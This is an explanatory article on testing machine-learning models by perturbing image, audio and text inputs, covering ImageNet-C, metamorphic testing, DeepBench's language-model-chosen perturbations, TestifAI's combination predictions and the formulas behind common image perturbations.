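# Testing the robustness of machine-learning models with domain-specific perturbations of image, audio and text inputs

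## What does it mean to test a model by perturbing its test inputs?

A machine-learning model is a program that its developers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They train it on labelled data, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, and then use it on unlabelled data. Robustness testing measures how well a model maintains its performance when inputs differ from its training examples. One common method is to take an existing test set, alter each input in a defined way, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. The alteration, called a perturbation, may blur a photograph, add street noise to a recording or put typing errors into a sentence. Images, audio and text are three modalities, or kinds of data that a model can receive.

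Speech researchers published noisy recordings for testing models in 2000, nearly two decades before image research had its standard benchmark of this kind, ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) cite those recordings in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C. The benchmark applies fifteen perturbations, at five severities each, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

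### What the ordinary test leaves out

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe the usual way to test a model. Developers randomly split their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between settings, and leave the test set alone until the end. The model's clean accuracy is the share of test items it gets right. Because the split is random, the test items come from the same cameras, hospitals or microphones as the training items, and the score estimates performance only on more data of that kind.

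The gap between a model's test results and its performance in use can be wide. One model graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, yet a field study in Thailand found that it could not grade many of the clinics' photographs because the lighting there was poor. The held-out test could have exposed this weakness only if the original collection had included enough badly lit photographs. Language models are similarly tested on tidy benchmark questions, while real users' questions contain typos, odd capitals and stray spaces. Romanou and colleagues (2026), as reported in Tran's *perturber* (2026), found that accuracy fell by up to 12% and that a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. If that holds generally, a buyer who picks the model with the higher score on clean inputs may well get the more fragile one.

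### The procedure

Let f be the model and (x, y) a test pair, where x is the input and y the correct answer. Let T be a perturbation of type p and severity s, for example motion blur at level 3. Over n test pairs, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x) = y]

accuracy under T = (1/n) Σ 1[f(T(x)) = y]

The loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy under T. (*Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) subtracts the other way round, so its robustness figures are usually negative.) The model, the test items and the answers y stay the same, so testers can attribute the loss to T. This only works if y is still the right answer for T(x), which testers have to check.

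Two practical rules help isolate one cause. First, Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's perturbations, because the benchmark is meant to test how a model copes with changes it has not seen. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. Second, testers usually apply one perturbation at a time. Tran's software library for altering text makes exactly one edit per call and fixes the random seed so that two laboratories get identical output. Anyone who chains edits also has to report their order, because it can change the result. Putting "hello world" into title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first gives "Helloworld".

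Suppose a model correctly labels 920 of a tester's 1,000 photographs. The tester then blurs all of them at three levels of severity, and the model labels 870, 780 and 610 correctly.

| Severity | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Loss against clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 920 | 92% | – |
| 1 | 870 | 87% | 5 points |
| 2 | 780 | 78% | 14 points |
| 3 | 610 | 61% | 31 points |

Plotting accuracy against severity for these four points gives a severity curve. Accuracy falls 5 points at first, from 92% to 87%, then 9 points and then 17. The average over the three blurred sets, about 75%, does not show that accuracy falls faster as the blur gets worse. A model that scored 75% at every severity would have about the same average, but it would be a poor choice where nearly all the blur is slight.

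The shape of the curve has to be interpreted carefully, though, because severity levels are labels without units. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much ImageNet-C's perturbations actually distort an image and found uneven steps between levels. A curve may therefore steepen partly because of how the levels are spaced. As *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) points out, heavy blur can also make a picture unrecognisable to people, and then a low score is hardly the model's fault. Some perturbations have only one severity and so produce no curve. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022), for example, uses five severities for edits to characters and words but only one for edits to whole sentences.

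A change in accuracy also shows only the net effect of a perturbation. The fall from 920 to 870 could mean that the model lost 50 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 90 and, by luck, gained 40, in which case at least 130 answers changed. Tran found an extreme case by swapping easily confused words. On every model he tried, the net change in accuracy was close to zero, but around fifty answers changed. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich define two quantities: the probability that f(T(x)) = y, averaged over a set of perturbations, and the probability that f(T(x)) = f(x). The second measures how often the prediction stays the same, whether or not it was right. One minus this value is the label-flip probability.

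### Four things people call robustness

Whether a model is robust can't be determined until a few details are specified. Freiesleben and Grote list four: what has to stay stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far the modifier may change, and how much change in the target is tolerable. In the blur example, accuracy is the target and the blur is the modifier. A tester who tolerates a loss of 10 points would call the model robust up to severity 1, while one who tolerates 15 points would also call it robust at severity 2. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from papers that use the word "robust" but specify these details differently.

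To measure *loss under perturbations fixed in advance*, the tester chooses the perturbations before looking at any particular model, applies the same ones to every model, and reports the average loss. This average measures how well a model handles only the ordinary mishaps on the tester's list.

*Loss under adversarial perturbations* is a worst-case measure. An attacker searches for a change that makes one particular model fail, usually within a small budget b that keeps the change hard to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the resulting score as the minimum, over all added changes δ smaller than b, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y, though in practice attackers often look for a separate δ for each input. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of invisible noise that leads a model to classify harmless moles as malignant with high confidence. Such noise is unlikely to occur naturally,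 so a model with a very poor adversarial score can still perform well on blurred or badly lit images. A model with a good adversarial score can also fail on heavily blurred images, because heavy blur changes an image by far more than the usual budget b. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a model considerably more stable under common perturbations.

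To measure *loss under natural distribution shift*, testers collect new data, say X-rays from another hospital with another machine, and score the model on them unaltered. This is closer to real use, but the new images have no original versions to compare with. If accuracy falls by 8 points, the cause may be the machine, the patients, the mix of diseases or the labelers' habits. A perturbation test is less realistic, but testers know what changed. Many authors conflate perturbations with distribution shifts, as the 2021 review points out. For example, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes both typing errors and newly collected medical images as "natural perturbations". The 2021 review proposes treating a perturbed input as an improbable draw from the usual data, and a distribution shift as a change in part of the distribution itself.

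*Formal guarantees* replace testing on a sample with a proof. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) defines certified robustness as a classification that is stable for every input within a certain range, which a test on 1,000 images cannot establish. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) stresses that such a certificate shows only that the prediction is consistent, so a wrong prediction can be certified. The range is also usually a distance in raw input values, and moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change those values by a very large amount, although viewers would not mind the shift.

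### A loan from software testing

People supply the labels in every labelled test set, but nobody has labelled the blurred photographs, so the tester reuses the labels of the originals. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of judging an output without a known answer. An oracle is any means of telling a correct output from an incorrect one.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the reported route is the shortest. But because the links are two-way, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even if the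 tester doesn't know the right distance. Their sample program, which had a bug planted in it, reported a distance of 34. Running it in reverse, and on two parts of the route separately, exposed the error. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, in a survey of the method, give the example of sin(x) = sin(π − x), which lets a tester compare the two outputs without knowing the correct value of either.

The general form is an implication. If the inputs stand in some relation, the outputs must stand in some other relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

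Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

and a perturbation test is the special case in which x₂ = T(x₁) and the required relation is f(x₂) = f(x₁): the answer should not change. It is also the commonest case in the catalogue of 191 relations that they compiled for language tasks. Other relations demand a different answer, for instance after someone adds "not" to a yes-or-no question.

Cho and colleagues found a violation in a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model output "neutral" for the original pair and "entailment" for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase is faithful, at least one output is wrong, and the tester can tell without a label. This makes test data easy to find, since any unlabelled text will do. Across some 560,000 such tests on three language models from 2023 and 2024, the relation failed 18% of the time on average.

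However, that figure is not an error rate. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind the experiments, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A false alarm occurs, for example, when an edit changes the meaning of the input so that a different answer becomes correct. The method also misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer before and after the edit. Where labels exist, comparing f(T(x)) with y catches these errors, which is why most robustness benchmarks start from labelled test sets.

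### Which "domain"?

The word "domain" has several meanings in work on robustness. In some work it means the modality, as in "the image domain", and a domain-specific perturbation is then one that makes sense for images but not for text. Elsewhere it means the application domain, the setting in which people use the model. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use it for fields such as healthcare and law. The title of a 2023 conference paper by Lambert, Schuster and colleagues, *Robustness analysis of machine learning models using domain-specific test data perturbation*, fits either meaning. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) ties "domain-specific" to a task such as reading comprehension or logical reasoning. A typing error would presumably be domain-agnostic in this sense, because it can occur in any written task. Freiesleben and Grote also use "domain" to mean the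 range of changes under consideration.

The important distinction for test design is between domain-specific perturbations, which imitate events that typically happen to data in a given modality or application domain, and generic ones, which are designed without regard to how the data arise.

| Modality | Generic | Domain-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Add a random value to every pixel | Smear the picture in one direction, as happens when a camera on a car moves during the exposure |
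| Audio | Add a random value to every sample, the successive measurements that make up a digital recording | Mix in street noise, chatter or wind |
| Text | Swap random characters for other random characters | Swap letters for their neighbours on the keyboard, or for look-alikes that scanning software confuses |

The border between the columns is not sharp. Hendrycks and Dietterich include random pixel noise in their benchmark because it can appear in low light. Setting the strength of that noise from measurements on a real camera makes this generic perturbation domain-specific without changing the formula. A perturbation can also look realistic without matching what happens in the domain. Becker and colleagues point out that a lens out of focus, a moving camera and the smoothing software inside a camera all produce what people would call blur, but each spreads differently across the picture.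 They argue that an object detector may cope with Gaussian blur, the textbook version, and still fail when the camera moves.

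## How is a set of domain-specific perturbations designed?

Designers of domain-specific perturbations start with the setting in which people will use the model, then work out a formula for each perturbation. In a hypothetical case, patients photograph skin lesions with their own phones and send the pictures to a clinic, where a model sorts the lesions into those a doctor should see soon and those that can wait. The clinic has a labelled test set, but its staff took those photographs with a steady hand in good light.

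### From an event to an operator

The designer first lists what happens to the photographs in use. The best evidence is a sample of pictures that patients have sent, including the ones staff rejected. The designer then identifies where each event occurs between the skin and the model.

| What happens | Stage | What the tester can vary |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow lamp lights the skin | Scene | Strength of the red, green and blue channels |
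| The phone throws a shadow on the lesion | Scene | Position and darkness of the shadow |
| The hand shakes | Capture | Length and direction of the smear |
| The phone focuses on the sleeve | Capture | Size of the disc into which each point spreads |
| The phone's software smooths away grain | Processing | Strength of the smoothing filter |
| A messaging app compresses the file | Processing | Compression quality |
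| The upload breaks off | Transmission | Share of the picture that is missing |

The stages also apply to other modalities. For call-centre audio, they would be the speaker and the room, the microphone, the noise-suppression software and the telephone line.

Next, the designer writes an operator for each event, meaning a function with one or more adjustable settings. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, a guide to running one of the toolkits described below, gives about the simplest example: a brightness operator with its factor set to 0.5 halves the brightness of the image. A shaking hand needs two settings, the length L of the smear in pixels and its angle θ. If x(u, v) is the colour at column u and row v, a basic version averages L pixels along a line:

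T(x)(u, v) = (1/L) Σ x(u + k cos θ, v + k sin θ), for k = 0, 1, …, L − 1

Setting L = 1 leaves the photograph unchanged, and larger values blur it more. Hands shake in every direction, so the tester draws the direction θ at random for each photograph, using a fixed random seed.

The operator should act on the raw photograph, before the model's preprocessing. If the model shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, a 20-pixel smear in the original becomes about one pixel long and probably does little harm. A tester who shrinks the photograph first and then applies the same 20-pixel smear blurs across 9% of the picture's width, which no ordinary hand tremor would do. This mistake is easy to make and hard to spot in a published result, because the code is the same in both cases and only its position differs.

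The designer needs measurements from the setting to choose the severity range. Kitware, a software company, advises in NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* that the range should match realistic operating conditions rather than an arbitrary sweep of numbers. The clinic could ask a few dozen patients to photograph a card printed with a small dot, then measure the length of the streak the dot leaves in each photo. Level 3 might then be the median length, and level 5 a length that only one patient in twenty exceeds. Kitware also advises testers to decide before the experiment how much loss is acceptable, since a two-point fall in detection accuracy may be harmless when a system counts vehicles but serious when it looks for threats.

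Some perturbations must change the annotation as well as the image. For example, if a model is tested on outlining a lesion and the perturbation bends the image, the correct outline must bend with it. Becker and colleagues warn that the usual software for one such perturbation, elastic distortion, leaves the annotations unchanged, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from the mismatch between image and annotation rather than from the model.

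### Cause and effect as separate labels

Becker and colleagues offer a ready-made scheme for placing events at a stage. They give every image perturbation two labels. The first is the stage where its main cause lies, which can be the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's processing software (including compression), or the transfer of the data and the system around it. The second is its main visible effect, with eleven kinds, including noise, blur, weather, colour, geometry and occlusion. Combining the labels gives twelve groups, such as sensor noise or weather in the environment. "Cause" here means only where a change enters the pipeline, and they do not claim to reconstruct from a finished picture what happened to it.

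To simulate blur, a designer needs to know its cause as well as its appearance. When a lens is out of focus, each point spreads into a disc whose size depends on the aperture and the object's distance, so the lesion can be blurred while the sleeve behind it is sharp. When the phone moves, points smear along its path for as long as the shutter is open. Dim light usually means a longer exposure, so this smear tends to occur in dark or grainy pictures. Smoothing software filters the image after capture, often equally across near and distant objects. The designer therefore needs a different setting for each cause (distance from the plane of focus, movement during the exposure, or filter strength) and has to consider which other image changes are likely to accompany it.

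The twelve groups only partly follow this distinction. The published assignments put defocus, motion blur and Gaussian blur in the same group, with the sensor and optics as their cause, although Gaussian blur is a mathematical filter that needs no lens. A designer who picked one perturbation from each group would therefore test only one kind of blur. Other assignments are debatable, and Becker and colleagues treat them as conventions. They attribute some noise to the sensor or the software, and a brightness change to the environment or the software.

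The scheme is better at exposing gaps. It contains 19 perturbations from ImageNet-C and its extensions, none of them in the group for transfer and system faults. Another collection, modelled on broken cameras, includes such faults, for example memory errors and a damaged data cable. When Becker and colleagues ran an object detector on 5,000 photographs with each perturbation in turn, the camera and system failures caused abrupt breakdowns that the standard perturbations hardly represent. The clinic's interrupted upload is such a fault, and a tester who borrowed only ImageNet-C would have left it out.

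### Experts, physics or a language model

Most benchmark designers choose perturbations by expert judgement. This takes little effort, and experts know of perturbations that no software library contains. A dermatologist, for example, might add the pen marks that colleagues draw around a lesion. But two experts may produce different lists, and a reader can't easily tell whether either is complete.

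Physical simulation removes some of that freedom. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package that reached version 1.0 in April 2026, offers perturbations for what happens before, inside and after the sensor. The most detailed ones rely on pyBSM, a library that models how an imaging system forms a picture. For these, the NRTK overview explains, the user describes the sensor and the scenario, and the software computes the picture that such a sensor would record. The user therefore doesn't choose a blur width, but adjusts quantities found on a data sheet: focal length, aperture, pixel spacing, and the share of incoming light that the sensor converts into a signal.

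Simulating the camera keeps related effects consistent. For example, a smaller aperture keeps more of the scene in focus but also lets in less light. Someone who adjusts blur and noise by hand can easily produce a combination that no real camera would. Simulation also lets engineers test a camera before it is built. But they have to know the camera's parameters, which is realistic for a satellite or a drone. It is much less realistic for the phones of several thousand patients, because phone makers rarely publish how their software sharpens and smooths images.

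Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025) recommends the toolkit for early screening, finding likely failure modes and comparing models. It rules out using the toolkit as the only validation of a model, a basis for certification or a precise forecast of performance in use. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, two Kitware engineers, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), call field data the gold standard and present simulation as a way to decide which field data to collect. For example, if a drone's detector is sensitive to simulated vibration, the next step is to fly the drone and record data with real vibration.

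### DeepBench

Both methods need a specialist. DeepBench, a framework from the University of Applied Sciences (HTW) in Berlin, uses a language model to choose the perturbations instead. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of its two versions at a German conference on artificial intelligence. *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) covers the second in a much larger study, but it is still under review, so its results are provisional.

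The user writes a short description of the application domain, such as frontal X-rays of knee joints graded for osteoarthritis. DeepBench puts this description in a prompt with a list of 16 perturbations, each explained in a line, and instructs a language model to select the useful ones and justify them. For food photographs, GPT-4o selected motion blur and gave a shaky hand as the reason. DeepBench then applies the selected perturbations to the user's images at several severities.

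For the 2026 version, Koddenbrock and colleagues tested whether language models select sensible perturbations and whether the selection stays the same when the question is repeated. They asked eleven models, from GPT-4o to small open models, to select perturbations for six application domains, ten times per domain with different random seeds. A majority vote over the ten runs determined the final set for each model and domain. The researchers compared these sets with two lists based on expert knowledge, an allow list of perturbations that a domain clearly needs and a deny list of those that make no sense there. The lists published with the 2025 version require brightness, contrast and random pixel noise in every domain, and add the following.

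| Application domain | Images and task | Also required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | X-rays and ultrasound; name the type of scan | Change of perspective | Clouds, rain, shadow |
| Driving | Cut-outs from street scenes; car, person, tram or truck | Motion blur, rain, shadow | Upside-down flip |
| Manufacturing | 15 kinds of industrial item | – | Clouds, rain |
| People | Small grey photographs of faces; seven emotions | Mirror image, motion blur, change of perspective | Clouds, upside-down flip |
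| Satellite | Aerial pictures; type of landscape or site | Clouds, mirror image, motion blur | – |
| Handheld | Photographs of food; name the dish | Mirror image, change of perspective | – |

GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B broke no rules, while Mistral-8x7B broke the most. Size did not explain the differences, since DeepSeek-R1-70B had more violations than the much smaller Gemma-3-27B or Phi-4-14B. Brightness, contrast and rotation appeared consistently across the domains, while clouds appeared for satellite pictures and rain for driving.

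This is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. The 2025 lists have rules for only 38 of the 96 possible pairs of sixteen perturbations and six domains. The rules cover obvious cases, such as ruling out rain for X-rays, but not the ones where a tester would want advice. Motion blur in handheld photographs, for which GPT-4o gave a sensible justification, is not on the allow list. The set of perturbations is also fixed, so no language model could have proposed pen marks or a broken upload.

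The wording of the 2025 prompt is also a problem, because it addresses the language model as an expert in data augmentation and requests recommended augmentations. Augmentation means altering *training* images so that a model learns from more variety, and some of the justifications fit that purpose better than testing. GPT-4o's justification for mirroring faces was that it increases the diversity of the dataset, which may be true but does not identify anything that happens to a photograph in use. A prompt about what goes wrong between photographing a scene and giving the image to the model might well produce a different set of perturbations.

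After fixing GPT-4o's selections, Koddenbrock and colleagues tested five vision-language models, which take both images and text, without extra training for the tasks: CLIP, SigLIP, ALIGN, LLaVA and Gemma. CLIP, for example, compares an image with the written names of the possible answers and returns the closest match. Averaged over all the results, CLIP was the most robust, Gemma was close behind, and LLaVA changed its predictions least often, but no model was best in all six domains.

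Such a ranking depends heavily on the measure, as the 2025 figures for only CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN show. On unaltered street scenes, ALIGN scored 86% and CLIP 74%. Perturbation added, on average, about ten times as many errors to ALIGN's total as to CLIP's. But ALIGN started so far ahead that its overall error rate on the perturbed images was only about 5% higher than CLIP's. The two are therefore nearly equal in total errors, but a buyer who wants stable performance would choose CLIP. The task also matters. In the medical domain, the models had to tell a chest X-ray from a knee X-ray or a mammogram, so a good score there implies little about diagnosis.

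In the 2026 study, models fine-tuned for medical or satellite images sometimes did better on clean images but could become less robust. Among versions of CLIP, larger transformer models tended to be more robust than those using the older ResNet design. Carefully filtered training data generally gave better results than larger, noisier collections, except on faces, where OpenAI's original CLIP did best. Koddenbrock and colleagues suggest that its training data happened to suit the task, but this is a guess because OpenAI has not released the data.

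Finally, they found that accuracy was lower where predictions changed more often. Across models, domains and perturbations, accuracy and label-flip probability had a correlation of about −0.90, and they conclude that the flip rate is a reliable substitute for accuracy where labels are missing. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model that was right about nearly every clean image loses a correct answer with almost every flip. The correlation also does not guarantee that flip rates will put two models in the right order. In the 2025 driving test, ALIGN changed its predictions about 9% less often than CLIP but lost more accuracy. The flip rate seems safer for finding out which perturbations hurt a given model than for choosing between models.

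A clinic could sensibly use all three methods. A language model could quickly draft a first list, doctors and technicians could correct and extend it, and physical simulation could cover the few events with measured parameters.

### When several things go wrong at once

When patients take photos in dim rooms, their phones often shake, and the messaging app then compresses the dark, blurred picture. A model may handle each of these problems alone but fail when they occur together. But testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. In *TestifAI*, a paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) count the tests needed for three perturbations when each can be applied at one of five severities or left out.

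| Perturbations applied | Tests if order is ignored | Tests if order counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 15 |
| Two | 75 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 750 |
| Total | 216 | 916 |

Each test runs the model on the whole test set, so 216 tests on 10,000 images require 2.16 million predictions. The fifteen perturbations of ImageNet-C would give 6¹⁵ combinations, about 470 billion, even if order were ignored. Assigning each event to a stage of the pipeline helps a little, because the pipeline fixes their order. For example, the hand always shakes before the app compresses the file.

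TestifAI runs only the tests with one or two perturbations and predicts the rest. If perturbations acted independently, multiplication would be enough. Suppose accuracy is 90% under the first perturbation, 80% under the second and 70% under the third. The prediction for the first two together is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and for all three 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. The tests with two perturbations show whether this holds. With N images per test, r the predicted accuracy and r̂ the measured one, Arif and colleagues add up the squared deviations, each scaled by its expected random variation:

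χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

If the sum is much larger than the number of tests in it, chance cannot explain the deviations, so the perturbations interact. The rule as stated also assumes a clean accuracy close to 100%. A model that scores 82% on clean images and loses no accuracy under either of two perturbations should still score 82% under both together, but multiplying the two accuracies gives 67%.

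Since the effects of perturbations are often not independent, TestifAI learns their interactions from data. It trains a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, on the results of the tests with at most two perturbations. The forest takes only the severity levels as input, such as contrast 2, scale 4 and blur 0, and estimates the probability that the model under test will answer correctly. To save more time, the software stops a test early once the measured accuracy has stabilized.

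Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against exhaustive testing on five tasks, which involved classifying handwritten digits, small photographs, street scenes and traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For three perturbations, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This share somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. A harder check compared predicted and measured accuracy averaged over the 27 combinations with all three perturbations at level 3 or above, none of which the forest had seen. The error reached 11 points on the worst task. Skipping the triple combinations reduced the number of predictions the tested model had to make by 58%, and early stopping increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on every task except the question pairs.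 With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two or fewer perturbations, and the average error was about as small as with three.

A tester can use the same procedure to estimate how unnatural a combined input has become, and so leave out pictures nobody could recognise. Adding up the severities is a poor way to estimate this. Arif and colleagues show two versions of one street scene, each with severity levels that add up to 10. They judge the version with four mostly mild changes plausible and the version with three stronger changes probably implausible.

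TestifAI can underestimate the severe failures that safety testers would worry about most. Its random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training tests, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the worst of them. If three moderate perturbations together cause a collapse in accuracy that no pair of them causes, the forecast will be too optimistic. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that such effects can mislead TestifAI, and found that adding a modest number of real tests with three perturbations improved its predictions for four. It would make sense for the clinic to use those tests for dim light, a shaking hand and heavy compression, since its own patients are likely to combine them.

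## How are images perturbed, and where do image models fail?

An image reaches a model as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. In this section, 0 stands for black and 1 for the brightest value the file can hold. An image perturbation is arithmetic on these numbers. Most benchmarks use the same few formulas, and each formula leaves out something that a real camera or scanner does.

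### The main operators

Gaussian noise adds a separate random value to every number:

T(x) = clip(x + σε, 0, 1)

Here ε comes from a standard normal distribution, σ sets the strength, and clip changes results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Testers use this to imitate the grain in low-light photos. In a black area, clipping removes the negative half of the noise, so with σ = 0.1 the average pixel value rises from 0 to about 0.04 and black becomes dark grey. Real grain also tends to clump, because a camera's software combines neighbouring pixels when it works out their colours.

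Part of the grain comes from light itself. Light arrives as photons, and a sensor that receives 100 of them on average may count 92 in one exposure and 107 in the next. The usual operator draws each count from a Poisson distribution:

T(x) = Poisson(λx) / λ

λ is the average number of photons at full brightness, and the random error has a standard deviation of √(x/λ). With λ = 100, this is 0.1 for a white pixel. For a nearly black pixel with x = 0.01 it is 0.01, so the noise is as large as the signal. The formula describes a raw sensor reading well. But ordinary image files store brightness on a curve that lifts the dark tones, and a tester who applies the formula to the stored values gets the wrong amount of noise in each tone.

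Medical scanners produce their own kinds of noise. The test protocol in *RobustMedSAM* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, uses Poisson noise for X-rays and CT, speckle for ultrasound and Rician noise for MRI. Speckle grows with brightness, as in x + σxε. Rician noise arises because an MRI scanner measures two components of a signal, each with Gaussian noise, and the picture shows their combined length:

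T(x) = √((x + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²)

Noise in an MRI image turns the black background around the patient grey, because each pixel's brightness is the length of a vector and cannot be negative. Adding Poisson noise to the pixels is more realistic for a plain X-ray than for a CT slice, because a CT scanner counts photons along many beams through the body and then computes the slice from those counts. That computation can turn errors in a few beams into long streaks.

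Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, an operation called convolution:

T(x)(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) · x(u − i, v − j)

The weights k add up to 1, and their pattern determines the kind of blur: a line for camera shake, a disc for an out-of-focus lens, a bell shape for Gaussian blur. The basic version ignores distance and mishandles bright lights. A headlamp may be fifty times brighter than the highest value the file can store, so a moving camera records it as a bright streak. The formula uses only the stored value of 1, so it produces a faint streak. Operators with the same name can also differ in strength. Becker and colleagues compared the "Gaussian blur" distributed with ImageNet-C with one from image-quality research and found that the same severity level gave visibly different pictures.

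JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

ĉ = q · round(c/q)

Lower JPEG quality means larger rounding steps, which erase fine detail and leave visible edges between the blocks. This perturbation comes closest to what happens in real use, because the tester can run the same software as a phone or website. But it usually doesn't reproduce the repeated shrinking and compression that pictures may go through as people forward them between apps. The "clean" image has often already been compressed as a JPEG. ImageNet-C stores all its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its noise test includes a little compression.

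A geometric change such as a rotation or an enlargement moves the pixels. For each position in the new image, the software works out where that point lay in the old one:

T(x)(u, v) = x(g⁻¹(u, v))

where g is the movement. The old position usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones, a step called resampling. A photograph rotated by ten degrees is therefore also slightly blurred, and it has empty corners that the software must fill with something. If accuracy falls, the black corners may be partly to blame. Nor can a flat transformation imitate a camera that steps to one side, because then near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view.

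Fog requires the distance d from the camera to each point:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the clear image, A the colour of the fog, β its density and t the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.03 per metre, the camera receives 74% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away, 22% from a car at 50 metres and 5% from a truck at 100 metres. Driving datasets recorded with laser scanners can supply these distances, but ordinary photographs do not contain them. ImageNet-C therefore draws a random cloud texture over the picture, which can hide a nearby pedestrian as much as a distant truck. The distance-based formula assumes even fog and omits the halos around lamps at night.

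From a satellite, all of the ground is almost equally far away, so t is nearly constant and the formula does little more than lower the contrast and tint the picture. *OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark for satellite and aerial images, uses this formula for haze and makes clouds by mixing in a synthetic pattern C, as αJ + (1 − α)C. These clouds cover the ground but cast no shadows.

### ImageNet-C as a template

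Most later image benchmarks resemble the one that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Its fifteen perturbations fall into four groups.

| Group | Perturbations | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, photon ("shot"), impulse | Low light, the random arrival of photons, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a glass pane, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards the object |
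| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, an enlarged low-resolution image, file compression |

Applying each of the 15 perturbations at five severities gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Where possible, the software also varies the details within a severity level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra perturbations for use during development: speckle, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation.

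The tests covered models from the years when image recognition was improving fastest. AlexNet, the oldest, misclassified 43.5% of the clean photographs, and the later ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. ResNet-50 also did better under every perturbation, but the improvement varied widely. It made 43% fewer errors than AlexNet when the brightness changed and only 11% fewer behind frosted glass. The benchmark's summary score, mean corruption error, averages the ratios of a model's errors to AlexNet's. Altering the photographs still reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about 5% more than it reduced AlexNet's, averaged over the perturbations. ResNet-50 did better on altered photographs because it was more accurate on clean ones. A later and much larger network, ResNeXt-101, reduced the loss of accuracy to about 80% of AlexNet's.

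A model that did well on clean photographs could also be weak against a particular perturbation. SqueezeNet slightly outperformed AlexNet on clean photographs but made 34% more errors under JPEG compression. In a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, each photograph changes gradually over about thirty frames. When the pictures changed in size, ResNet-18 gave a different answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time.

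### Radiology and other medical scans

Medical researchers adopted this format, sometimes along with perturbations that do not suit their images. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, which applies seven of the ImageNet-C perturbations to chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal scans and microscope images of cells. The paper describes all seven as realistic in clinics, but one of them is zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject. No such movement occurs during a chest X-ray. Zoom blur makes more sense for endoscopy, where the camera does move towards the tissue.

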